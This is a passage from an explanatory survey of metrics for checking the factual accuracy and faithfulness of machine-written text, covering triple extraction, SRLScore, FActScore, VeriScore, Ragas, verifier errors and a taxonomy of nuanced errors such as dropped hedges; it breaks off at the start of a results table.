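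They therefore moved to a fixed list of relations from Wikidata, a database of facts about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. The list includes *date of birth*, *educated at* and *member of sports team*. An extractor that works correctly produces the same triple from both sentences about the town. One extractor produced only four triples from Simon's biography: his date of birth, citizenship, birthplace and occupation as an actor. These triples are easy to compare, but they leave out all his films and plays.

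Goodrich and colleagues built two main extractors. One finds the names in a text and then chooses a relation for each pair of names in the same sentence. The other reads the whole text and writes out triples directly, so mistakes in one step don't carry over to the next. To create training data, they matched Wikipedia articles with Wikidata automatically. If Wikidata listed a relation between an article's subject and another name in the article, they treated the article as stating that relation.

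This shortcut produced many wrong labels because Wikidata is incomplete. Two people checked triples that the direct extractor had found but that were automatically labelled false. For 78 per cent of them, both agreed that the article implied the fact.

#### Tests with altered texts and human ratings

Goodrich and colleagues first tested their metrics on Wikipedia texts in which they had swapped dates, places and people. In one example, they swapped the dates and cities of Barack Obama's birth and wedding. They calculated that the altered texts should score about 31 per cent. The texts scored 97 per cent on ROUGE-1, 87 per cent on the OpenIE metric, 65 per cent with the direct extractor and 59 per cent with the extractor that classifies pairs of names. The last two therefore detected many of the errors but still missed a large share.

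They then asked four people to rate the factual accuracy of 30 machine-written texts about actors and 30 on random subjects, on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters considered only claims that the reference supported or refuted. A text with no such claims received a 1. The figures below are Spearman correlations with these ratings.

| Metric | Actors | Random subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
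| ROUGE-2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| OpenIE triples | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fixed list, pairs of names | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Fixed list, direct extraction | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Fixed list, direct extraction, skipping sentences without names | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The fixed list clearly improved on free-form triples, but the evidence that triples improve on ROUGE is much weaker. The best triple metric's correlation was about 0.03 higher than ROUGE-2's on actors and 0.02 higher on random subjects, and with 30 texts chance can easily move a correlation by 0.1 or more. On random subjects, two of the three fixed-list metrics did worse than plain word overlap. The actors were also an easier test by design, because their biographies consist largely of facts that the extractors handled well.

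#### The asthma errors as triples

Suppose that an ideal extractor has a list with all the relations it needs for the asthma source. Each faulty output then yields one triple:

| Error | Triple from the output | Closest triple from the source | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | (drug, cut night-time attacks by, 40 per cent) | (drug, cut night-time attacks by, 30 per cent) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
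| Swapped roles | (clinics, raised, price) | (maker, raised, price) | No score | 0 of 1 |
| Dropped hedge | (drug, helps in, severe asthma) | (drug, helps in, severe asthma) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The wrong number now reduces the score to zero. Swapping the roles does too, but only without the filter. The filter discards the swapped triple because the source has no information about the clinics raising anything. A metric for faithfulness should therefore omit the filter and count every unmatched output triple as unsupported.

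The dropped hedge goes undetected because a triple has no separate field for "may". Some later systems add qualifiers to triples for this reason. A free-form extractor could keep "may help in" as the relation, but exact matching would also reject the faithful rewording "might help in".

### Rewording, pronouns and missing relations

Real extractors make mistakes, many of which lower the scores of faithful text. The sentence "The manufacturer now charges more" could become (manufacturer, charges, more), which shares no words with (maker, raised, price). A fixed list of relations would help only if it included one for price rises and the program could identify "manufacturer" and "maker" as the same company. Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge that their extractors may have difficulty even with "wife" or "husband" in place of "spouse", and with a relation negated by "not".

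Pronouns cause a different problem. In the asthma source's claim that "it" may also help in severe asthma, "it" refers to the drug mentioned in the previous sentence. Working out which words refer to the same thing is called coreference resolution. Without this step, the source yields the triple (it, helps in, severe asthma), which doesn't match an output about "the drug". *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* gives coreference as one reason why comparing single sentences is not enough. Another is that a summary sentence may paraphrase several parts of the source.

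A fixed list of relations also makes some facts impossible to check. Wikidata's relations suit biographies, but a list built for biographies has no obvious relation for a clinic that stops prescribing a drug. Language models that extract triples, as in RefChecker, do not need such a list. Even for relations on the list, the accuracy of Goodrich and colleagues' direct extractor varied widely, with an F1 score of 0.96 for dates of birth, 0.62 for places of education and 0.54 for cast members.

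#### Adding semantic roles

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) introduces SRLScore, a metric meant to solve several of these problems. It extracts facts from the source, so it needs no reference. For each verb, a program identifies up to seven elements: who acted, any negation, the action, what it affected, who received something, when and where. The sentence "Mueller gave Mary a book yesterday in Berlin" becomes (Mueller, none, gave, a book, Mary, yesterday, in Berlin). The passive version yields the same roles, although its grammatical subject is different.

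SRLScore gives partial credit instead of requiring a complete match. For each fact in the output, it finds the source fact with the highest value of:

> Σ (weight of the role × similarity between the two entries) ÷ Σ (weights of the roles filled in the output's fact)

The metric then averages these values over all the facts in the output. It can measure similarity by exact match, shared words or similar word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. It divides by the weights of the filled roles, so it doesn't penalize an output for leaving out a date or a place.

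The paper also tests simpler versions of the metric, which lets readers see where the improvement comes from. The figures below are Pearson correlations with human labels on three sets of news summaries. Two come from QAGS, a collection of labelled summaries of CNN/DM and XSum articles.

| Metric | QAGS, CNN/DM | QAGS, XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Triples with Goodrich and colleagues' filter | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
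| Triples with SRLScore's partial credit | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| All seven roles | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing the filter with partial credit rather than from the extra roles. All versions do poorly on the XSum summaries, which reword their articles more heavily. Adding coreference resolution raised the XSum correlation from 0.20 to 0.27 but did not help on the other two sets. It also increased processing time on the CNN/DM set from about 2 to 19 seconds per summary.

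With partial credit, a fact with one wrong element can keep most of its score. In the asthma example, the version with swapped roles matches the source on the action and the price but not on who acted, so it scores 2/3 with equal weights and exact matching. In a real case from the paper, an article reported the retirement of the cricketer Chris Tremlett, and the summary called him James. SRLScore gave the summary 0.87, while the human raters gave it 0. Faithful rewording can still score low. When an article said that the head of a company was "to step down" and the summary said that its chief executive "will resign", the score was 0.10, although the raters found the summary faithful.

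SRLScore also ignores any role that the output leaves empty, including the one for negation, so it penalizes an added "not" but misses a dropped one. If a source said "The maker had not raised the price", the output "The maker raised the price" would score 1. SRLScore misses the dropped hedge too, because none of its seven roles records how certain a claim is.

#### Combining scores and softening the match

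Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, score names, relations and quantities separately and combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest. Two quantities match if they differ by no more than 5 per cent, so changing the asthma trial's 30 per cent to 40 would count as an error but changing it to 31 would not. The three scores were almost uncorrelated, which supports the argument that a metric for one kind of fact misses errors in the others.

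The combined score had a system-level correlation of 0.66 with human ratings on SummEval, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE, but the lead is uncertain because only 16 systems were compared. The formula compresses scores into a narrow range. If the source, reference and output contain exactly the same names, the name score is about 0.50. If the output's names are all invented and the reference's names all come from the source, it is still about 0.30. A complete failure on one kind of fact therefore lowers the combined score much less than a harmonic mean normally would.

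Katwe and colleagues allow for rewording by comparing triples with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They count two triples as the same if their similarity is at least 0.85. But a triple with one wrong element may also be very similar to the right one.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested this danger on whole passages. A language model wrote two versions of each passage, a faithful rewrite in a different style and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one near-copy, a magnesium surface became a beryllium surface. A small embedding model scored the near-copy as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58 per cent of 8,327 cases. After Adeola trained the model to score the faithful rewrites as closer, it still scored the near-copy as closer in about 71 per cent of cases. The rewrites averaged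 about five times the length of the originals, so the difference in length may explain part of the result before training.

Adeola also found that shared names can outweigh wrong relations, which Adeola calls "entity overpowering". One summary of an article about Liverpool football club named the right people and stadium but made false claims about a player and drug use. Experts rated its consistency at 2 out of 5, yet its similarity to the article rose from 0.41 with the original model to 0.89 with the model trained to be sensitive to facts. Training lowered the similarity for another summary, from 0.87 to 0.64. That summary quoted the footballer Filipe Luis as doubting that he was a player for Atletico Madrid, whereas the article reported that he wanted to stay at Chelsea. Over all 1,600 SummEval summaries, training reduced the correlation with experts' consistency ratings from 0.21 to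 0.02. Adeola attributes this mainly to omissions, because the model had been trained to treat any missing fact as a difference, and a summary leaves out most of its article.

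## Facts as short claims written by a language model

A language model can write each fact as a short sentence instead of a triple, which leaves room for a date, a condition or a "may". Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, break the usual procedure into three steps:

1. Extraction: a language model splits the output into short claims.
2. Evidence: a search program looks for passages that bear on each claim.
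3. Verification: a verifier, usually another language model, reads the passages and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

The score is the share of claims that the verifier labels as supported. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the common way to check long answers.

### FActScore and its three assumptions

The best-known metric of this kind is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, designed for long texts that mix true and false statements. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit for such texts. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. FActScore therefore counts atomic facts:

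> f(output) = number of the output's atomic facts that the knowledge source supports ÷ number of its atomic facts
>
> FActScore of a model = average of f over all the prompts that the model answers

The knowledge source is whatever text the user chooses to trust. The average excludes prompts that the model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones.

The definition rests on three assumptions:

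- Whether the knowledge source supports a fact is beyond debate.
- Every fact has the same weight.
- The pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap with one another.

Min and colleagues tested the metric on biographies, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source, because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. They warn that the metric does not apply to facts that are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable".

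The first two assumptions can fail even on a text as short as the asthma source. Careful readers could disagree about whether fewer night-time attacks support the claim "The drug improved patients' sleep". A false claim that the drug works in severe asthma could change a prescription, but it counts no more than a mistake about the trial's length.

The third assumption sometimes fails even for Wikipedia, where a table listed one award for the first-time director of the film *Kick*, while the text of an article mentioned several. To find errors before correcting them, *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner, which allows for such conflicts. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and each passage from a reliable source starts with a high one, such as 0.99. A model estimates how strongly the passages support or contradict the claims and one another,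 and FactReasoner combines these estimates into a new probability for each claim. Claims above 0.5 count as true and those below as false.

### The human study and the automatic estimate

For the original study, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each biography into atomic facts, annotators corrected the lists, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5. ChatGPT's score ranged from 80 per cent for well-known people to 16 per cent for the most obscure. These systems are long out of date, but the study still shows what goes into the score.

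Irrelevant facts count as failures. Annotators marked about 15 per cent of PerplexityAI's facts as irrelevant to the person, often because the system had copied search results. If those facts were excluded, its score would be roughly 85 per cent.

In a sample of 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13. For another 7, the annotators had to read a whole page, often to confirm that it didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. Five were subjective statements, and 3 were annotators' mistakes.

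Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the study also introduced an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model with the passages, the fact, and the question "True or False?" A stricter variant requires the fact to pass a second test as well, in which another model hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates how likely that word is.

The error rate below 2 per cent in the study's summary is the gap between the estimated and human scores for a whole system, not the share of facts that the verifier got wrong. Getting below 2 per cent depends on picking the best variant for each system. The strict variant with a LLaMA model was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI.

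This measure reveals little about single facts. Labelling facts at random gives a score of about 50 per cent, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score, while the same LLaMA model without the second test was off by 14.1 points. ChatGPT was better at verifying individual facts, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported ones, so they did not cancel out.

### Web search, longer claims and triples

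SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against the web instead of Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE keeps FActScore's extraction prompt but adds steps to replace vague references such as "he" with names and to discard claims that are not relevant enough to check. In Metropolitansky and Larson's reproduction (*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, 2025), a model then writes five Google queries for each claim, refining them as it goes, and collects the top three results from each.

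Song and colleagues object that SAFE and FActScore try to check everything. SAFE extracted these claims from one description of a museum: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. SAFE also extracted the claim "3.2 is a number".

The metric VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as a time or a place. For example, VeriScore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim. Annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with those from SAFE and preferred VeriScore's 93 per cent of the time.

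Longer claims are sometimes unavoidable. One output said that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Splitting this into a claim about the victory and a claim about his reputation would leave the main point unchecked, because evidence for both would not show that the victory strengthened his reputation.

VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. When annotators applied this rule to 320 claims and their search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore merges the last two groups, so the label "unsupported" usually means that the search found too little evidence. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from this label whether a model hallucinated.

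*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write triples and a verifier to label each one as entailed, contradicted or neutral. Hu and colleagues compared triples with other units on 2,100 responses, using the same seven verifiers for each unit. A response counted as contradicted if any part of it was. On a scale of 100, the average F1 score over the three labels was about 5 points higher for sentences than for whole responses, and 10 points higher for triples. Short free-form claims, like those of FActScore, scored only about 1.5 points higher than whole responses. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping claims.

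Triples can leave out dates as well as hedges. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

The pipeline is also slow. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore extracts 23 claims from a typical response of 14 sentences, and that scoring the response takes about 60 calls to models and search engines and 100 seconds. Their VeriFastScore uses one small model, trained to extract and verify all the claims in a single pass, and is 6.6 times as fast. Its scores for single responses correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. Zheng and colleagues' EAVer groups related claims and reuses the evidence it finds for them. It needs about 3 searches per response, compared with 107 for SAFE.

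### Adding a target for length

Because precision alone favours short, safe outputs, SAFE introduced F1@K, which rewards a response for containing up to K supported claims. It is the F1 score of factual precision and a recall that compares the response with a target number, whatever the claims are about:

> recall = number of supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if there are more than K

A response with no supported claims scores 0.

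For each type of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted per response across all the models. K was 32 for a set of questions on objects and concepts, and 11 for a set of everyday conversations with a chatbot. The table applies both targets to three imaginary responses.

| Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall, K = 32 | F1@32 | F1@11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
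| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

With K at 32, the response with 16 false claims ranks first and the one with none ranks last, but the order is reversed with K at 11. In practice, two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and 43.5 on VeriScore, and Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter answers, about 9 sentences instead of 16.

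Papers also calculate the score differently under the same name. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 and sets K to the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower target. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate recall by dividing the total number of claims, supported or not, by K. With their method, the first response in the table has a recall of 0.63 and a score of 0.70. Adding two false claims would raise the score to 0.71.

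### Retrieved documents as the source

The same procedure measures faithfulness when an output is supposed to be based on a given source. *Ragas* (Es et al., 2023) applies it to systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. A language model first turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. It is then given the retrieved text and the full list of statements, and for each statement it writes a short explanation and a yes or no on whether the text supports it.

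> faithfulness = statements that the retrieved text supports ÷ all statements

This is factual precision with the retrieved documents as the source. It needs no separate search for evidence, because the verifier is given everything that the answering model was given. It does not measure whether the documents are correct or relevant, which Ragas leaves to other scores.

Es and colleagues tested the metric on an easy task, using 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT answered one question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Annotators chose the more faithful answer of each pair, and the Ragas scores matched their choices in 95 per cent of cases. Scores from 0 to 10 given directly by ChatGPT matched in 72 per cent, although some of the gap may come from tied scores, which Es and colleagues broke at random.

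The events were too recent for ChatGPT to have learned about them in training, so many of the answers it gave without the page were probably guesses. A metric that can distinguish guesses from answers based on the page may still miss a dropped hedge.

### One summary, several scores

Suppose a model summarizes the asthma source as "In an eight-week trial, the drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent. It also helps in severe asthma." The second sentence drops the source's "may". A strict verifier passes a claim only if the source states it with at least as much certainty, while a lenient one passes it if the source describes roughly the same relationship between the same things.

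| Claims extracted from the summary | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent in an eight-week trial and also helps in severe asthma. | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| The drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent in an eight-week trial. The drug helps in severe asthma. | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The trial lasted eight weeks. The drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent. The drug helps in severe asthma. | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
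| There was a trial. The trial lasted eight weeks. The drug cut night-time attacks. The cut was 30 per cent. The drug helps in severe asthma. | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The trial lasted eight weeks. The drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent. The drug may help in severe asthma. | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first four lists all describe the summary accurately, yet the strict verifier's score ranges from 0 to 0.8. The error in the second sentence lowers the score less when the extractor splits the accurate first sentence into more claims.

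In the last list, the extractor has put the hedge back, so the error never reaches the verifier. Checking whether the summary entails each extracted claim would not catch this, because "The drug helps" entails "The drug may help".

If the summary had faithfully kept the "may" but the extractor had dropped it, a strict verifier would penalize the summary for a claim it never made. VeriScore's rules exclude hypotheticals and opinions, so an extractor following them might classify the hedged sentence as one of these and leave it out of the score.

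Verifiers also tend to judge long claims leniently. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which the extractor did not split a statement with several parts, and the system accepted the whole statement on evidence for only some of those parts.

### Three points of failure

A pipeline can fail at extraction, in the search for evidence or at verification. Zheng and colleagues measured the combined effect on FaStFact-Bench, a set of responses whose claims people had labelled, by calculating the share of unsupported claims that each pipeline accepted as supported. The share was 47 per cent for FActScore, 50 for VeriScore, 66 for SAFE and 36 for both VeriFastScore and EAVer. Claude Opus 4.8, without search, accepted 42 per cent. These figures concern factuality and do not show which step failed.

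#### Extraction

An extractor can invent claims, miss them or change them. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes an output that gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor writes the correct date instead, the claim passes and the score goes up.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured such errors on answers by Microsoft Copilot. They compared three earlier extractors with their own, Claimify. It first removes unverifiable content, then resolves ambiguous wording from the context, and finally splits what remains into claims. If it can't resolve an ambiguity, it skips the sentence, so any error in it would go unchecked. Claimify skipped at most 5.4 per cent of sentences for this reason.

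The table gives the main results as percentages, except in the first column. DnD is an extractor that splits a sentence and adds missing context in one step. An element is a single piece of information in a sentence.

| Extractor | Claims tested | Claims that the answer entails | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
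| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 |

Invented claims were rare except with DnD, but omissions were common. VeriScore missed 44 per cent of the verifiable elements, so any hallucinations among them could not affect its score. SAFE missed far fewer, but its claims also included most of the opinions and other unverifiable material. The number of claims varied almost fourfold between methods, which alone would make the final scores hard to compare.

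Claimify's developers ran this comparison, using GPT-4o for most of the judgements. When they checked by hand, they agreed with 97 per cent of GPT-4o's coverage labels and 75 of its 80 entailment labels. When they used Google for searches, restoring missing context changed the verdict on 11 to 13 per cent of claims, depending on the extractor.

VeriFastScore also misses claims. A manual review of 21 responses found that it had missed claims in 29 per cent of them, but that none of the 401 claims it extracted was invented.

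#### Evidence

A verifier can't make up for a passage that the search failed to find. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues separated this problem from errors of judgement in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) by checking the same 293 claims twice with the same model. The claims came from fact-checking benchmarks, not from model outputs. The system first searched small collections that held little besides the relevant evidence, then searched about twenty million passages from Wikipedia or large archives of web pages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower in the second round, and letting the model run further searches did not recover the loss.

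In the first round, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, even though it had found the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these 33 cases, the verifier did not reach a verdict. In the other 18, it reached one, but the program's consistency rules overturned it.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The verifier found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions and explained that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it.

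*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim into parts improves accuracy when each part has its own evidence and reliable labels. If the evidence isn't specific to each part, or the labels are noisy, splitting can make no difference or reduce accuracy.

Checking faithfulness to a short article requires no search because the whole article fits in the verifier's prompt. Long documents are still difficult for small verifiers, so Hu and colleagues had to split them into pieces of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and combine the results. A claim and the condition that limits it can then fall in different pieces.

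#### Verification

The choice of verifier can change a score more than the choice of model being tested. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with freely available models and had four of them verify the atomic facts from the original human study. The resulting scores are percentages.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
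| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

PerplexityAI scores 53 per cent with Qwen as the verifier and 82 per cent with Olmo. Qwen's score is within 0.3 points of the human score for InstructGPT but 19 points below it for PerplexityAI. Even so, all four verifiers ranked the systems in the same order as the annotators did.

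Lage and Ostermann then scored ten models with Olmo as the extractor and Gemma as the verifier. The resulting scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those from both original versions of FActScore, but they were much lower. GPT-4, for example, received 50 per cent instead of 73 or 60. A FActScore therefore means little unless the verifier is named, even if the ranking of models is sound.

Some verifiers also rely on what they learned in training instead of the source text. Hu and colleagues found that Claude 2 tended to label neutral claims as contradicted for this reason. This is a basic fault in a measure of faithfulness, which is supposed to check claims against the source.

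Verifiers can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims in peer review, analyses 150 errors that five verifiers made on supported claims. In 55 per cent of cases, the verifier had the right passage and recognised the substance of the claim, but did not rate it as fully supported because the passage did not repeat some detail, such as an exact count or a threshold. Another 36 per cent came from failures to find the passage. The sample contained only supported claims, so it could not show whether the verifiers were also too lenient.

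*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) reports that a small verifier accepted some claims merely because they shared words with the document, and rejected others because the document did not spell out every component. The verifier also confused negations and times. A verifier that relies on shared words would accept "The drug helps in severe asthma", which shares almost all its words with the source but leaves out "may". A verifier that requires every detail to match would probably catch the omission, but it would also reject many faithful paraphrases.

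## What counts as a nuanced error

The dropped "may" is a nuanced error. An output contains a nuanced error if its names, its numbers, and who did what to whom in each statement all match the source, but a careful reader would still come to believe something the source does not support.

An error can be small without being nuanced. If a summary dates a vaccine's approval to 2018 instead of 2019, it makes a small error that anyone who compares the two dates will find. The dropped hedge is a nuanced error, but it isn't small, because it could change a prescription.

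The harm from an error doesn't always grow with its size. In basketball, a player who reaches ten in two statistics, such as points and rebounds, has a "double-double", which reporters treat as the sign of a good game. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan point out in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (2023) that reporting nine rebounds as ten can therefore be worse than reporting them as eight.

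### What carries the meaning

The table sorts errors by the part of the text that carries the altered meaning. It also shows which kinds of fact could expose those errors, assuming perfect extraction and matching and a metric that checks only what the output contains. "Words" means single words, with their endings ignored and small words such as "after" left out.

| What carries the meaning | Faulty rendering | Words | Names and numbers | Triples | Short claims |
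|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | The clinics raised the price. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | The drug cut night-time attacks in adults with asthma. | No | No | If the triple has room for "mild" | Yes |
| Certainty | The drug also helps in severe asthma. | No | No | If the triple has room for "may" | Yes |
| Links between statements | Two clinics stopped prescribing the drug, and the maker raised the price. | No | No | No | If one claim gives the order of both events |
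| Implication | Two clinics stopped prescribing the drug after the eight-week trial. | No | No | No | If a claim spells out what the sentence suggests |
| Omission | The researchers said the drug may also help in severe asthma. | No | No | No | No |
| Emphasis | The maker raised the price of the drug, and two clinics stopped prescribing it. In a trial, it cut night-time attacks. | No | No | No | No |

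Swapped roles are a borderline case. They change who did what to whom, so they fall outside the definition, but a metric that counts words or names can't detect them.

The link between the two events in the fourth row is hard to check because only the order of the clauses suggests it. If the output said that the maker raised the price "because" two clinics had stopped prescribing the drug, a claim could state the false link and a verifier could reject it. Because the order of events can suggest a false link without stating it, researchers have tested metrics on texts with reordered events.

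The sentence about the eight-week trial is literally true, since the clinics did stop prescribing the drug after the trial. But it suggests that they stopped because of the results, when according to the source there was a price rise after the trial and before they stopped.

A metric that only checks the facts in the output cannot detect errors of omission or emphasis, because those facts are all correct. Recall would fall when the output leaves out "which they did not test", but it would fall just as much for a harmless omission. To distinguish harmful omissions from harmless ones, a metric would have to identify which missing facts change the meaning of those that remain.

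### Seven types of error in news summaries

FRANK was an early attempt to measure which errors metrics detect. Pagnoni and colleagues collected 2,250 summaries, using five systems to summarize 250 CNN/DM articles and four to summarize 250 XSum articles. Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences and assigned every unfaithful one to one or more of seven types. The examples below misreport an article about the first Ebola vaccine. The last column gives the percentage of faulty summaries with each type of error. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a summary can contain several types of error.

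| Type | What is wrong | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | The action or relation itself | Regulators rejected the vaccine (they approved it) | 10 |
| Entity | A participant, or the role it plays | Regulators approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | 36 |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | Regulators approved the vaccine in 2014 (it was 2019) | 13 |
| Coreference | A pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say" follows a sentence that names no people | 10 |
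| Discourse link | The order of statements, or the logic that connects them | Scientists run trials first and then sequence the virus | 3 |
| Out of article | Information that the article does not contain | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | 27 |
| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." | 12 |

Only some of these errors are nuanced. Wrong discourse links usually are, but the circumstance type combines wrong dates, which are easy to check, with wrong degrees of certainty, which are not. No type covers misleading omission or emphasis. Annotators used the category "other" for only about 1 per cent of errors, but this is weak evidence that the seven types are complete. The annotators judged whether each sentence was factual, so they had little reason to mark a true sentence that misleads by what it leaves out.

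The mix of errors changed as the systems improved. Entity errors occurred in roughly 34 per cent of summaries by the oldest CNN/DM system, a 2015 design, and in 6 per cent of those by the newest, BART. Coreference and linking errors fell much less, from about 15 to 9 per cent, and most of those that remained involved pronouns. The BART figures are based on only about 60 faulty summaries.

To compare the metrics, Pagnoni and colleagues combined the error types into three groups: errors within a statement (relation, entity and circumstance), errors between statements (coreference and links) and content that nobody can verify (out of article and grammar). The table gives the partial Pearson correlations with all groups included, then what they found when they left out one group at a time.

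| Metric | What it checks | CNN/DM | XSum | Strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Word sequences | 0.11 | 0.16 | Best on unverifiable content, negative within statements |
| OpenIE | Triples | 0.16 | 0.00 | Best within statements |
| BERTScore (precision) | Word vectors | 0.35 | 0.18 | Best on unverifiable content, low within statements |
| FEQA | Answers to questions | −0.01 | 0.02 | Negative both within and between statements |
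| QAGS | Answers to questions | 0.13 | −0.02 | Best within statements, negative between them |
| DAE | Grammatical links, using entailment | 0.25 | 0.04 | Good in all groups, highest of all metrics between statements |
| FactCC | Sentences, using entailment | 0.36 | 0.07 | Highest of all metrics within statements, near zero between them |

ROUGE and OpenIE are the fact-based metrics in this table, although ROUGE compared each summary with a reference summary, not with the article. DAE is a borderline case because it splits a sentence into grammatical links between words and checks each one with an entailment model. OpenIE triples record who did what, so that metric responds mainly to errors within a statement. ROUGE counts shared words, so it mostly detects material from outside the article. DAE's lead on errors between statements probably reflects pronoun errors more than errors of order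 or cause, because the latter were so rare.

These results are out of date, since the summarizers are from 2015 to 2020 and none of the metrics used a language model to write short claims.

More recent models also have trouble with links. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) used language models to insert FRANK's types of error, except grammar errors, into faithful texts, then asked other models to name the type of each error. In 30 cases, the inserted error reversed the order or logic of two events. GPT-5 classified 5 of these correctly and o3 none, while the best prompted models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2, classified 8 each. The same four models correctly classified 64 to 80 per cent of wrong relations. Some of them may have noticed the reversed links but misclassified them.

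Bai and colleagues trained two small models on similar artificial errors, and the models classified 87 and 89 per cent of the reversed links correctly. Models can therefore learn to recognise such errors, at least when the same procedure produced the training and test examples.

The types also don't include a separate category for errors of certainty. Bai and colleagues classify "The company grew" as a wrong relation when the source has only a forecast of growth, whereas FRANK puts certainty under circumstance. Two studies can therefore classify the same dropped hedge differently.

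### Names, numbers, words and context in basketball reports

A match report can mislead even if all its statistics are correct. One example states that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the opposing team. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, call this a context error, a statement that is literally true but misleading in context.

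They organised a competition to find errors in basketball reports that three neural systems had written from match statistics. Three annotators first marked every error in 90 reports, each spending 20 to 30 minutes per report. The competing teams received 60 annotated reports for training, and the other 30, with 622 errors, were used for testing. The annotators judged whether statements were true in the world, so the task measured factuality, although most of the facts could be checked against the statistics.

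Besides errors in names, numbers and context, the annotators marked wrong words, such as "strong" for a poor first half, and statements they could not check. The table shows recall, here the percentage of the marked errors that each method found.

| Method | Name | Number | Word | Context | Not checkable | All errors |
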